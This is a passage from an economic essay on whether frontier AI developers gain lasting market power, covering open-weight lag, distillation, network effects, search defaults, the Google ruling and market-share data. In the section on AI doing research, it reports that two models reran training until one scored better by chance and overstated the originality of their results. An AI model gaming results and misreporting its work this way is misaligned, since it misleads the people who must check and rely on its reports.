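DeepSeek's $5 million covers only the final training run, not the research before it. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's spending on research computing as at MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would be roughly $22 million to $42 million. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure has similar omissions and that anyone can now reproduce a model like V3 for about $5 million. That is true of V3, but a firm trying to catch the current leader needs methods that nobody has published yet.

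Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, a more recent case, supports them better. It came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index of overall capability, against 150.0 for GPT-5, with about 9% of GPT-5's estimated compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, it would have fallen only to about 61% in that time. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative, but it would have to be too high by a large factor to explain the difference.

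Part of the explanation may be that followers learn from the leader's outputs, a practice known as distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The leader may have spent billions of dollars developing the skills reflected in those answers, but the follower gets worked examples without having to work out how to produce them. At Anthropic's current price for Opus 5.5, 100 billion tokens of answers would cost about $2 million. The follower still has to train a base model, choose useful questions and discard bad answers.

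A leader can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, but it cannot prevent distillation while it sells answers to the public, because competitors can use those answers to train their own models. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects only part of the leader's investment.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. The researchers had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

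Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch tested whether differences between models were significant by repeatedly resampling the test results and recalculating the index. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. By these scores Kimi was at least five months behind, but given their uncertainty, the two models may be equally capable.

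Using a different method, Mozilla estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months in September 2026. It used data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. The length of a task is the time a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to the horizons of open and closed models and measured the delay between the two trends. Closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month delay means that closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models could.

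Mozilla also found that open models' horizons doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems doubtful, since Epoch's average lag has lengthened. *How far behind are open models* (2026) likewise finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

That analysis used 17 sets of tests and measured how long after the first closed model an open model reached each score, such as 50% or 55%. It dated each lag by the open model's release. The lag was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers of open models may be training on the public questions or very similar ones. Some of the difference could also come from outside hosting companies that run open models badly, and several of the "private" tests were not entirely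 private.

Newer measurements of particular skills mostly fall in between. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and, in September, about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

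A reasonable estimate of the lag is four to six months on familiar tests and somewhat longer on unfamiliar ones. This is the delay between public releases, so it doesn't account for any better model that a closed developer has built but not released. The uncertainty greatly affects estimates of what a developer gives up by opening its model. If being ahead is worth $1 billion a month, a four-month lead is worth $4 billion and a nine-month lead $9 billion.

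### What a few months' lead is worth

Goldstein and Salib argue that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. A follower can therefore limit the leader's profits without matching it on every task. According to Mozilla, both open and closed models could do tasks of under eight hours, only closed models could do tasks of eight to twelve hours, and neither could do longer ones.

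However, that range may contain valuable work. Suppose a company pays an engineer $1,000 for a job. The best closed model completes 80% of such jobs, a free open model completes 70%, and the engineer does the rest. The ten-point difference saves the company an average of $100 per job, so it would pay up to that much more per job for the closed model. Running costs of a few dollars would hardly affect the decision.

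This premium lasts only if no other developer offers an equally good model. The leader's closest rivals are usually other closed models. In Epoch's data from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. These gaps are much smaller than the average gap of eight points between open and closed models. A developer that kept its weights secret would therefore still have to compete with several others that did the same.

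A short lag also limits how long each model is profitable, but a developer that replaces its model every four months can stay ahead indefinitely if the premium on each model pays for the next. The lag does not fully measure how far a follower is behind the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

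Whether buyers will pay for the leader's advantage depends on the work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led the open Kimi K3 by 92 points in expert-graded professional work, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. K3 ranked first in website coding. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* suggested that some users don't need a better model once a cheaper one is good enough, particularly when a person still checks the code. Those users would leave the leader even if its lead never shrank.

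Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. That revenue reflects what buyers would pay when there were few good substitutes, so it does not show what they will pay now that substitutes are available.

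Keeping a model's weights secret can still be valuable when profit margins are thin. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four developers each take in $10 trillion a year and competition reduces their profit to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each. They present this as a modest reward in a world economy of $672 trillion, but it is a large sum for a developer to risk by publishing its weights.

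### Followers need someone to follow

A follower's costs are low partly because leaders pay for the experiments that fail, and followers can learn what worked from papers and new hires. If the leader stopped selling its best model and used it only internally, followers could no longer train their models on its outputs, a method called distillation, and would learn of new methods more slowly. The present lag therefore depends on what leaders choose to sell and publish.

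Followers can keep catching up cheaply only if leaders have enough money to keep leading. If followers removed the leader's whole premium as soon as a model came out, no firm could recover the cost of being first. Leaders would spend less, and followers would have to pay for more of the progress themselves. A low cost of catching up therefore cannot by itself keep a market both competitive and fast-moving.

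Goldstein and Salib accept that some profit is necessary. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which innovation is greatest when firms face competition but can still profit from a new product. They think AI may be near this point, with about four firms earning a temporary premium before others catch up. This is plausible, but the lead has to last long enough to pay for the next model, and the estimated shortfall on GPT-5 suggests it doesn't always.

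### If AI does the research

A leader could become harder to catch if its own models did the research. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* describes an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a better internal model speeds up work on its successor. The lead then grows with each generation and could end in monopoly. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* similarly predicts that the first companies to automate AI research would gain a decisive advantage.

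AI lengthens the leader's lead only if it speeds up the leader more than its followers. Suppose a follower is four months behind and AI then doubles both firms' pace. The same distance now takes two months to cover, so the lag shrinks. Suppose instead that AI doubles the leader's pace but raises the follower's by only half. Over two years, the leader makes 48 months' worth of progress at the old rate and the follower makes 36. The gap grows from 4 months' worth of progress to 16, which takes eight months to cover at the leader's new pace, so the lag doubles from four months to eight.

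Developers already use models for parts of this work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how the larger model carried out the later stage of the smaller one's training, which shapes its skills and behaviour. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle incremental research between major changes of approach, but that no AI system could yet design its successor without human help.

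Epoch tested whether AI models could do a harder task, inventing a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that two models each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The models had to find an improvement as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it.

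OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous count, and 15% after adjusting for slower training. Most of its method seems to have come from earlier work. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports overstated how original the results were. A person would have to check all such work, which reduces the time it saves.

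The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training but still failed to match the original result. They evidently had trouble carrying out a known idea, as well as thinking of a new one. But this is only one task, and the two models that attempted it without having seen the paper are no longer the latest. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

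The newest evidence also shows AI falling short of full automation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to Google's documentation, Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, estimates about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing such a threshold by late 2027.

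A moderate difference in research speed would be enough for a lead to grow, even without full automation. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models, had AI agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. None found a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 and Opus 5, both closed models from Anthropic, did much better than the others. They chose better experiments and interpreted noisy results more accurately.

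Companies trailing Anthropic can also buy access to these models, but not to any that it keeps for its own staff. If a developer published the weights of a strong research model, rivals could use it to develop their next models faster as well as sell it themselves, so the developer would lose more than sales.

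## What platform and software markets show about concentration

A follower that builds an equally good model cheaply still has to persuade customers to use it. Microsoft launched its Bing search engine in 2009 and has spent heavily on it, yet most Americans still search with Google. Economists variously attribute such lasting dominance to network effects, defaults and habit, what a firm learns from its users, and spending on software that smaller rivals can't match. Some of these forces operate in AI markets, while others are largely absent, and their effects on a chatbot on a phone differ from their effects on a model that programmers pay for by the token.

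### Network effects in video game consoles

A telephone is useless if nobody else has one. Game consoles have an indirect version of this network effect, because studios write more games for a console that many people own, and the games attract more buyers. Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance* explains that this feedback can turn a small early advantage into a very large market share without any misconduct by the winner.

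Whether it does depends on how much buyers' tastes differ. Suppose two consoles cost the same. The keenest fan of each would pay t dollars extra to have it instead of the other, and everyone else falls evenly in between. A console is worth α dollars more if everybody owns it than if nobody does, and console A is better than console B by q dollars. Finding the buyer who is indifferent between the two gives:

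A's share = 1/2 + q / (2(t − α))

If t is $100 and q is $10, A gets 55% of buyers without network effects. Its share rises to 75% when α is $80 and 100% when α is $90, although A is still only $10 better. When α is above $110, the whole market could go to B if enough people expect it to.

The result changes if studios multi-home, meaning they release games for both consoles. A game available on both gives buyers no reason to prefer the more popular console. If half of the benefit comes from such games, the effective α falls from $80 to $40, and A's share drops from 75% to 58%.

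Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta (2010), in *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, estimated how much network effects concentrated the market for late-1990s consoles, mainly Sony's PlayStation and the Nintendo 64. In their model, buyers consider the games they expect to appear later as well as those already on sale. They compared the model's predictions with and without network effects, and estimated that after about two years of competition, network effects had raised the leading console's share by more than 20 percentage points. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the model, because nobody can observe the same market without network effects.

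Studios later released more of their games on several consoles. Corts and Lederman point out that a studio deciding whether to write such a game considers the owners of every console it will run on, so the owners of one console indirectly benefit the owners of the others. In the American market from 1995 to 2005, they found evidence of these network effects between consoles. This may partly explain why a market that one console had nearly monopolised came to support three.

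AI models have no obvious direct network effect, as Amodei also argued, since an assistant's answers don't improve when a user's friends join. They do have an indirect one, because software companies write connectors that let an assistant read a calendar or search a company's files, and they will write them first for assistants with many users. But many of these connectors work with several assistants. Anthropic published a common standard for them, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Connectors built to that standard can work with all three companies' assistants, much like games that run on every console.

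Goldstein and Salib note that even strong network effects need not produce a monopoly if customers can easily switch suppliers or use several at once (multi-homing), or if the market divides into segments. TikTok grew despite Facebook's huge user base, and MySpace quickly lost its users to Facebook. In AI, some people may pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because one is better at mathematics and the other at code.

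### Defaults and habit in web search

Searching the web with Bing takes no more effort than searching with Google, and nobody needs their friends to use the same search engine. But Google is usually the default, so people get it unless they change a setting. They might keep it because switching is a nuisance, they never think about it, or they believe the alternatives are worse.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran a field experiment with American desktop users to separate these explanations. They made one group choose a search engine, paid another to use Bing for two weeks, and switched the default to Bing for a third.

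Requiring people to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. If the nuisance of changing a setting had been the main obstacle, many more people should have switched. People paid to try Bing came to think better of it, and about a third wanted to keep using it. Many people in the third group never switched back to Google, which suggests that they weren't paying much attention to which search engine they had.

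According to the estimates, removing all these frictions would double Bing's market share. Google would still be well ahead, because Bing starts from such a small share. The researchers write in ProMarket that Google is better than Bing, but by less than users think. The experiment covered desktop computers, and the results may differ on phones.

A chatbot that comes with a phone or browser could benefit from the same inattention. Users' overestimates of quality may matter even more for AI, because the leading models change every few months, so someone who tried a rival a year ago has an outdated opinion of it. A business that spends millions of dollars on tokens has much more reason to keep testing alternatives.

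### The Google search case

A dominant firm can also pay to be the default option. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search through deals with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers. PPC Land's *Google appeals DOJ search ruling, asks to pause data sharing remedies* reports that Google paid $26.3 billion under these deals in 2021 and that it had about 90% of the search market.

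A rival might not outbid the incumbent for a default deal, partly because the incumbent has more to lose from the rival's entry than the rival has to gain. In the Cournot example used earlier, a monopolist earns $100 billion, and each of two competing firms earns $44 billion. If the deal determines whether the second firm can enter, the monopolist will pay up to $56 billion to keep it out, while the entrant will pay no more than $44 billion to get in. The amounts differ because competition lowers the two firms' combined profit. If several AI developers already compete, none has a monopoly profit in AI to defend, but Google could still use its search profits to buy placement for its AI products.

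The court therefore included AI in its remedies. No witness at the 2023 trial had described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Google may no longer bar phone makers from carrying competing AI products, or require them to carry its Gemini app to get a licence for its app store. It may still pay for default placement, but the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) limits each contract to one year.

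Google also has to share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors at marginal cost. For five years, they can buy its search results for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year and a declining share after that. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) names OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble staying qualified. The court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or show users a screen for choosing a search engine. It said nobody had shown that such screens increase competition, which fits the small effect Allcott and colleagues measured.

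Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole verdict, while the Justice Department and the states want stricter remedies. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the states object to Google's continued payments to Apple and others. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026. The appeals court has not ruled, so rivals don't know how long they will keep the access they have won.

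### Learning from other people's searches

The court also found that default deals had deprived rivals of data, such as the clicks a search engine can use to learn which results people find useful. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the court's account of the resulting feedback loop, in which better results attract more users and advertisers, and the advertising revenue pays for more default deals. According to the ruling, as quoted in *Google antitrust ruling impact on search*, Microsoft would need 17.5 years to collect the clicks and queries that Google gets in 13 months.

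How much extra traffic helps a search engine depends on how common the query is. Suppose 25% of people would click on one result and 20% on another. A search engine has to show each about 1,100 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, so it needs about 2,200 searches. A small engine that receives the query ten times a day needs 220 days, while an engine with 16 times the traffic needs two weeks. But if the small engine gets 100,000 searches a day for a popular query, it has enough data within about half an hour, so being 16 times faster hardly matters.

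Research on search engines has found much the same pattern. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues compared Google with a small search engine and varied how much data the small engine's algorithm could use. With enough data, its results were similar in quality to Google's. The overall difference in quality came from less popular queries. Schaefer and Sapi studied logs from Yahoo's search engine and found that results improved as more people searched for the same thing, and improved faster when Yahoo knew more about those people.

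Other evidence suggests that the advantage from search data is modest. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker found little sign that search results became less accurate when companies had to delete old logs sooner. Allcott and colleagues estimated from Microsoft's records that access to Google's click data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click by only about one percentage point. These estimates assume that search engines stay roughly as they are today, so they may miss what a rival could build after years with more data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute worries that the remedy could be ineffective because the court narrowed the data Google must share too far.

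Rivals can also use what a leader has learned without having its data. Sen (2024) describes a small search company that used the market leader's autocomplete service to find candidates for its own search suggestions. AI developers do something similar when they train on a leading model's answers.

### User data and reinforcement learning

Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters much less for AI than for search. Developers used to improve their models mainly by training them on more human-written text, and a company with more users could collect more of it. Since late 2024, progress has relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. To make a model better at mathematics, a developer needs hard problems with checkable answers, which it can write or generate itself.

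They also think that additional user data becomes less useful and eventually harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, partly because training had given too much weight to what users liked. More training on mathematics problems does not have this particular drawback, because the problems have right answers.

But users can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The coding company Cursor used their feedback to train Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. Training rewarded the model when programmers accepted a suggestion and penalised it when they rejected one. In September 2025, Cursor reported that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28% more often. A rival without users could not have collected that feedback. However, Cursor measured its own product, and autocomplete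 suits this method unusually well because programmers accept or reject each suggestion immediately. Useful feedback on a legal brief or a business plan may come months later or never reach the developer.

Users also show a developer which tasks they need done and where its agents fail, so it can build better training problems. This benefit is hard to measure, but it probably makes user data more valuable than Goldstein and Salib suggest when they call it "to a first approximation, irrelevant". Developers often lack permission to use the data, because they commonly promise business customers that they won't train on it.

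Not everyone expects the old feedback loop to weaken. In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that market power comes increasingly from controlling how new data is generated and who can use it, and less from owning a large stock of data. On this view, an assistant that people use every day is valuable because they go through it to get whatever they ask for. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues, by contrast, that rivals with better software have generally overcome an incumbent's larger store of user data. Google's long dominance of search is a difficult case for that argument, but its index, default deals and quality also contributed, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of data.

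Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, distinguishes learning across users, where one person's data improves the product for everyone, from learning within a single user's history. Goldstein and Salib's argument is about learning across users. An agent that remembers a person's files, colleagues and past corrections becomes more useful to that person even if the developer never trains on that data.

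Suppose an experienced agent saves its user ten more minutes a week than a new one, and the new one needs 26 weeks to catch up. If it learns at a steady pace, the user loses an average of five minutes a week during that time, or 130 minutes in total. At $60 an hour, switching costs $130. If a rival's subscription is $5 a month cheaper, the user would need 26 months to recover that cost, long enough for several new models to appear.

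An agent's memory of a customer helps its developer keep that customer. Someone who has never used an agent has no memory to lose, so rivals can compete for new customers on equal terms. Memory therefore need not concentrate the market in one firm, but it can let several firms keep higher margins on their existing customers. This effect is weaker if users can export what an agent has learned. Users can easily paste a page of stated preferences into another assistant, but years of corrections and half-finished projects would be harder to move.

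### Software spending and superstar firms

American industries became more concentrated in the decades after 1980, including many without strong network effects. James Bessen, in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020), linked much of this to software that firms develop for their own use. Such software can help a retailer manage more products and stores than its competitors. The retailer pays for the software once and benefits more from it as the business grows. An AI developer benefits from a trained model in much the same way.

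Bessen found that industries that relied more on their own information technology became more concentrated, and that the four largest firms in an industry gained most from it. This reliance accounted for most of the rise in concentration. Because dominant firms may be able to afford more software, Bessen used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of dominance on software spending from the effect of software on dominance.

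*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used American census data from 1982 to 2012. The four largest firms' average share of an industry's sales rose from about 38% to 43% in manufacturing and from about 15% to 30% in retail. Industries that became more concentrated tended to innovate faster. The paper attributes the rise in concentration to tougher competition, which moved customers to the most productive "superstar" firms, perhaps because the internet had made it easier to compare suppliers.

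In *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2019), Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon accept that concentration in the 1990s mostly came with efficiency. But they find that after 2000 it came with weaker investment, slower productivity growth and higher prices, which they interpret as a sign that barriers to entry had risen. Efficiency and entry barriers can each explain concentration in different industries and periods, so a rising market share is poor evidence of market power unless prices and investment also indicate it.

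Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found that local concentration fell in many industries where national concentration rose. When a national chain opens a store in a new town, its national market share grows, but local concentration may fall because shoppers there have another store to choose from.

So far, AI looks more like the efficient kind. Developers spend heavily on research, and prices for a given level of capability have fallen. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI's o3 once cost $10 per million input tokens, while GPT-5, a more capable model also released in 2025, cost $1.25. A firm that felt safe from competition would be unlikely to charge so little. But low prices now don't rule out market power later, since a firm may accept low margins if it expects rivals to give up.

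AI's effect on competition in the industries that buy it is a separate question from concentration among AI developers. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, model firms that must pay a fixed cost to use AI and find that the relationship between AI use and concentration changes direction as AI spreads. The software Bessen studied gave large firms an advantage partly because they kept it to themselves. By contrast, a small firm can pay by the token to use a frontier model or download an open-weight one, so it may gain abilities it could not afford to develop, even if only a few developers supply the models.

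### Cloud computing's lasting oligopoly

Amodei compares the future of AI to cloud computing, the renting of computers and storage over the internet. Three firms have led the cloud market for years, even though a company's rented servers do not become more useful when other companies use the same provider, at least not in the way a telephone becomes more useful as more people get one.

Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 1,410, and the many smaller providers add little, so the market is not highly concentrated under the American guidelines. Margins have remained high anyway. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of about $46 billion on sales of about $129 billion in 2025, a margin of 35%.

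National markets can be more concentrated than the world market. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud services. It found that both had earned returns above their cost of capital for years and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year.

Customers rarely switch cloud providers, because their data and software are already with one of them. Providers have charged fees for transferring data out, programmers write applications around one provider's databases and tools, and staff learn to work with its systems. Some customers also commit to a minimum amount of spending in return for a discount. A company may use two providers (multi-homing) and still find it expensive to move an application from one to the other. Multi-homing therefore puts less pressure on cloud prices than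 it would if customers could shift work freely.

Firms have been able to enter the cloud market if they could afford years of losses. Google's cloud division did not report a quarterly operating profit until 2023, about fifteen years after the company launched its first cloud service. Google's advertising profits covered the losses. Such funding has become harder to match as data centres have grown more expensive.

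Amodei's comparison therefore fits the number of firms better than it fits how they keep their margins. A cloud provider stores its customers' data, which makes it harder for them to leave. A basic request to an AI model contains everything the model needs, so the customer can send the next one to a competitor. Without that lock-in, several AI developers could survive and still lose most of their margins to competition. A cloud provider that sells models from several developers is also in a strong position, because its customers can switch models without moving any data, and it may take some of the profit from AI that would otherwise go to the developers.

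### Models, assistants and agents

Of the forces that concentrate these markets, scale is the main one that also applies to selling plain access to a model. A programmer can send the same request to several models and compare the answers, or have a routing service do it automatically. Switching still takes some work, since instructions tuned for one model may work less well with another and a careful company will test the new model before relying on it. But no equivalent of a phone's default setting keeps a large customer from considering other models. Developers selling this product keep their margins mainly by having a better model, so they have an unusual amount to lose by publishing its weights.

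Consumer assistants are closer to search. Most people will not run tests to find out whether a rival has improved, and the company that controls the phone or browser can put its own assistant in front of them. If the experiment with Bing is a guide, a leading assistant could keep many users for some time after another became equally good. The experiment also suggests that a challenger could win users over by giving them a reason to try its product for a couple of weeks. Free versions let people do this without paying, though they also mean that winning a user may bring in little money.

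Agents could have the highest switching costs of the three. A company that gives an agent access to its email, accounts and internal software has to check those permissions again before trusting another supplier. If it switches, it also loses what the agent has learned, unless it keeps a record in its own files. Buyers who insist on keeping that record can change the underlying model fairly easily. If the supplier keeps the record, the market will look more like cloud computing, with several firms that each earn a healthy margin from customers who seldom leave.

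Agents might also weaken defaults elsewhere, because software can compare suppliers for every task. An agent that did this and picked the cheapest adequate model would put much more pressure on prices than a person who always opens the same app. The effect depends on who provides the agent, since a developer has little reason to send its customers' work to a competitor.

Some developers keep customers because their product stores the customers' history, already has the permissions it needs, or is set as the default. A rival would need to copy more than the model's weights to replace such a product, so its developer could publish the weights and still keep many customers. A company that sells only access to its model would immediately face rivals offering the same model.

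## How concentrated the AI market is now

In November 2025, three developers of closed models received about 88% of what American enterprises spent on API access to AI models. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on a service that gives applications access to models from many developers. A few firms seem to control the market when it is measured by enterprise spending, but usage on that service suggests that buyers will use whatever model is cheap.

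The law professor Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers four ways to measure market shares: revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic. People deploy models in so many ways that comparable data for the whole market is hard to find. Thomas argues that where nobody can calculate proper shares, researchers have to look directly at how competition works and should survey buyers.

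### What each measure leaves out

Revenue is the measure most relevant to the release decision, because a developer earns its economic rent from paying customers. But a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays the developer nothing, so revenue shares understate competition from open models. Suppose closed models earn $9 million and hosted open models earn $1 million. If a bank then replaces a $1 million closed-model contract with a free open model on its own servers, the open share of revenue rises only from 10% to 11%.

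Token counts give a better idea of how much people use each model, but they don't distinguish idle chat from legal drafting. An agent may also need many more tokens than a chatbot to finish one job. And no one can see all the traffic. Services that pass requests on to developers count only the requests that go through them, and sometimes not all of those. AIMultiple notes that OpenRouter's usage statistics, for example, omit requests that customers pay for through their own accounts with a developer.

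Download counts are more useful for comparing open developers with each other than with closed ones, whose models nobody can download. A file that someone tried once also counts the same as one that serves a million customers. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) combined downloads of about 1,500 open models with other evidence, such as how many new models people had built on them. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead.

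Web traffic mostly reflects the use of consumer chatbots. The estimates AIMultiple uses cover visits to AI products' websites from computers and phones. They exclude requests that software sends directly to a model, which is the way many businesses use AI, and they count a free user the same as a subscriber.

### Where the 88% comes from

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites the 88% figure as a sign of dangerous concentration. Its author works for Reflection, a company that develops open models. The figure comes from a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, which came first in the results.

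For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues at Menlo Ventures (2025) asked 495 decision-makers at American enterprises to estimate what share of their AI work ran on each model. They weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI applications and compared the results with published finances, so the shares approximate money spent. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open models had about 1%.

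The three leaders' shares give an HHI of at least 2,770, well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The same three firms contributed 2,693 in 2023, when OpenAI had 50% of the market and Anthropic had 12%. OpenAI lost almost half its share over the next two years, but the three firms' combined contribution to the index barely changed.

Langfuse (2025), whose software records what AI applications do, found a very different ranking when it analysed activity at more than 20,000 organisations in September 2025. OpenAI had 55% of the activity, Google 13% and Anthropic 7%. Menlo estimated spending instead, which could explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's models are expensive. The customers probably differ too. Neither survey covers consumer subscriptions, so neither gives the developers' shares of all AI revenue.

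### Tokens on Vercel's gateway

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs an AI Gateway that lets programmers send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. According to its *AI Gateway production index*, more than 200,000 teams used the gateway in the seven months to April 2026. Consumer applications generated 63% of the gateway's tokens in April, and business applications generated 30%.

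Open-weight models had 11% of the gateway's tokens in April, 29% in June and 36% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) put the share at 56% in August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put it above 70% by October. These figures may be too low, since Vercel's July count includes only four open-weight developers, all Chinese: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai.

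The same models accounted for only 14% of spending in August, while Anthropic's accounted for 64%. Vercel calculates spending from developers' published prices, so these shares don't reflect private discounts.

The gateway also looks more concentrated when measured by spending than by tokens. In April, Anthropic had 61% of spending, Google 21% and OpenAI 12%, which gives an HHI of at least 4,306, roughly that of a market with two equal firms. The four largest shares of tokens were 38%, 26%, 13% and 10%, which give an HHI of at least 2,389, about the same as a market with four equal firms.

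Open models do even better on OpenRouter, where the investor Tunguz found they had 69% of classifiable tokens in June 2026. But people usually choose a gateway to compare and switch models, so gateways attract the customers most likely to try a cheap one. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating Vercel's figures as shares of the whole market. Only about one in eight enterprise customers of Vercel's gateway was running an open-weight model in June.

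The proportion seems to be lower still among American businesses more generally. The payments company Ramp tracks AI purchases using billing data from 70,000 companies (Willison, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. Billing data could easily miss a model that a company runs itself or gets as part of another product.

| What the figure counts | Customers | Date | Open models' share | Source |
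|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using open or Chinese models | American companies on Ramp | September 2026 | 3.6% | Roytburg |
| Estimated spending | American enterprises | November 2025 | 11% | Tully and colleagues |
| Spending at list prices | Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | 14% | Kitson |
| Tokens | Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | 56% | Kitson |
| Tokens | OpenRouter | June 2026 | 69% | Tunguz |

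### How both figures can hold

The gap between spending and tokens is mostly a matter of price. In this invented example, customers buy 100 billion tokens in a month.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Spending | Running cost per million | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 60 billion | $0.20 | $12,000 | $0.15 | $3,000 |
| Closed models | 40 billion | $2.40 | $96,000 | $1.20 | $48,000 |

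Open models process 60% of the tokens but account for only 11% of spending. If three developers supplied all the closed models, they would receive 89% of spending and earn 94% of gross profit. If a company other than the developer hosts an open model, the developer might get none of the $3,000.

Vercel's actual figures for August imply a similar difference in price. Closed models had 44% of tokens and 86% of spending, so their average token cost nearly eight times as much as an open model's. Their share of spending on Vercel's gateway was close to the 89% in the Menlo survey. That may be partly a coincidence, because the two sources cover different customers nine months apart.

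The spending figures suggest that a developer could give up a lot of revenue by publishing its weights, at least if its model is good enough for the expensive work. A developer that looked only at tokens might miss this and conclude that closed models have already lost and that it would give up little.

### Falling prices and uncertain margins

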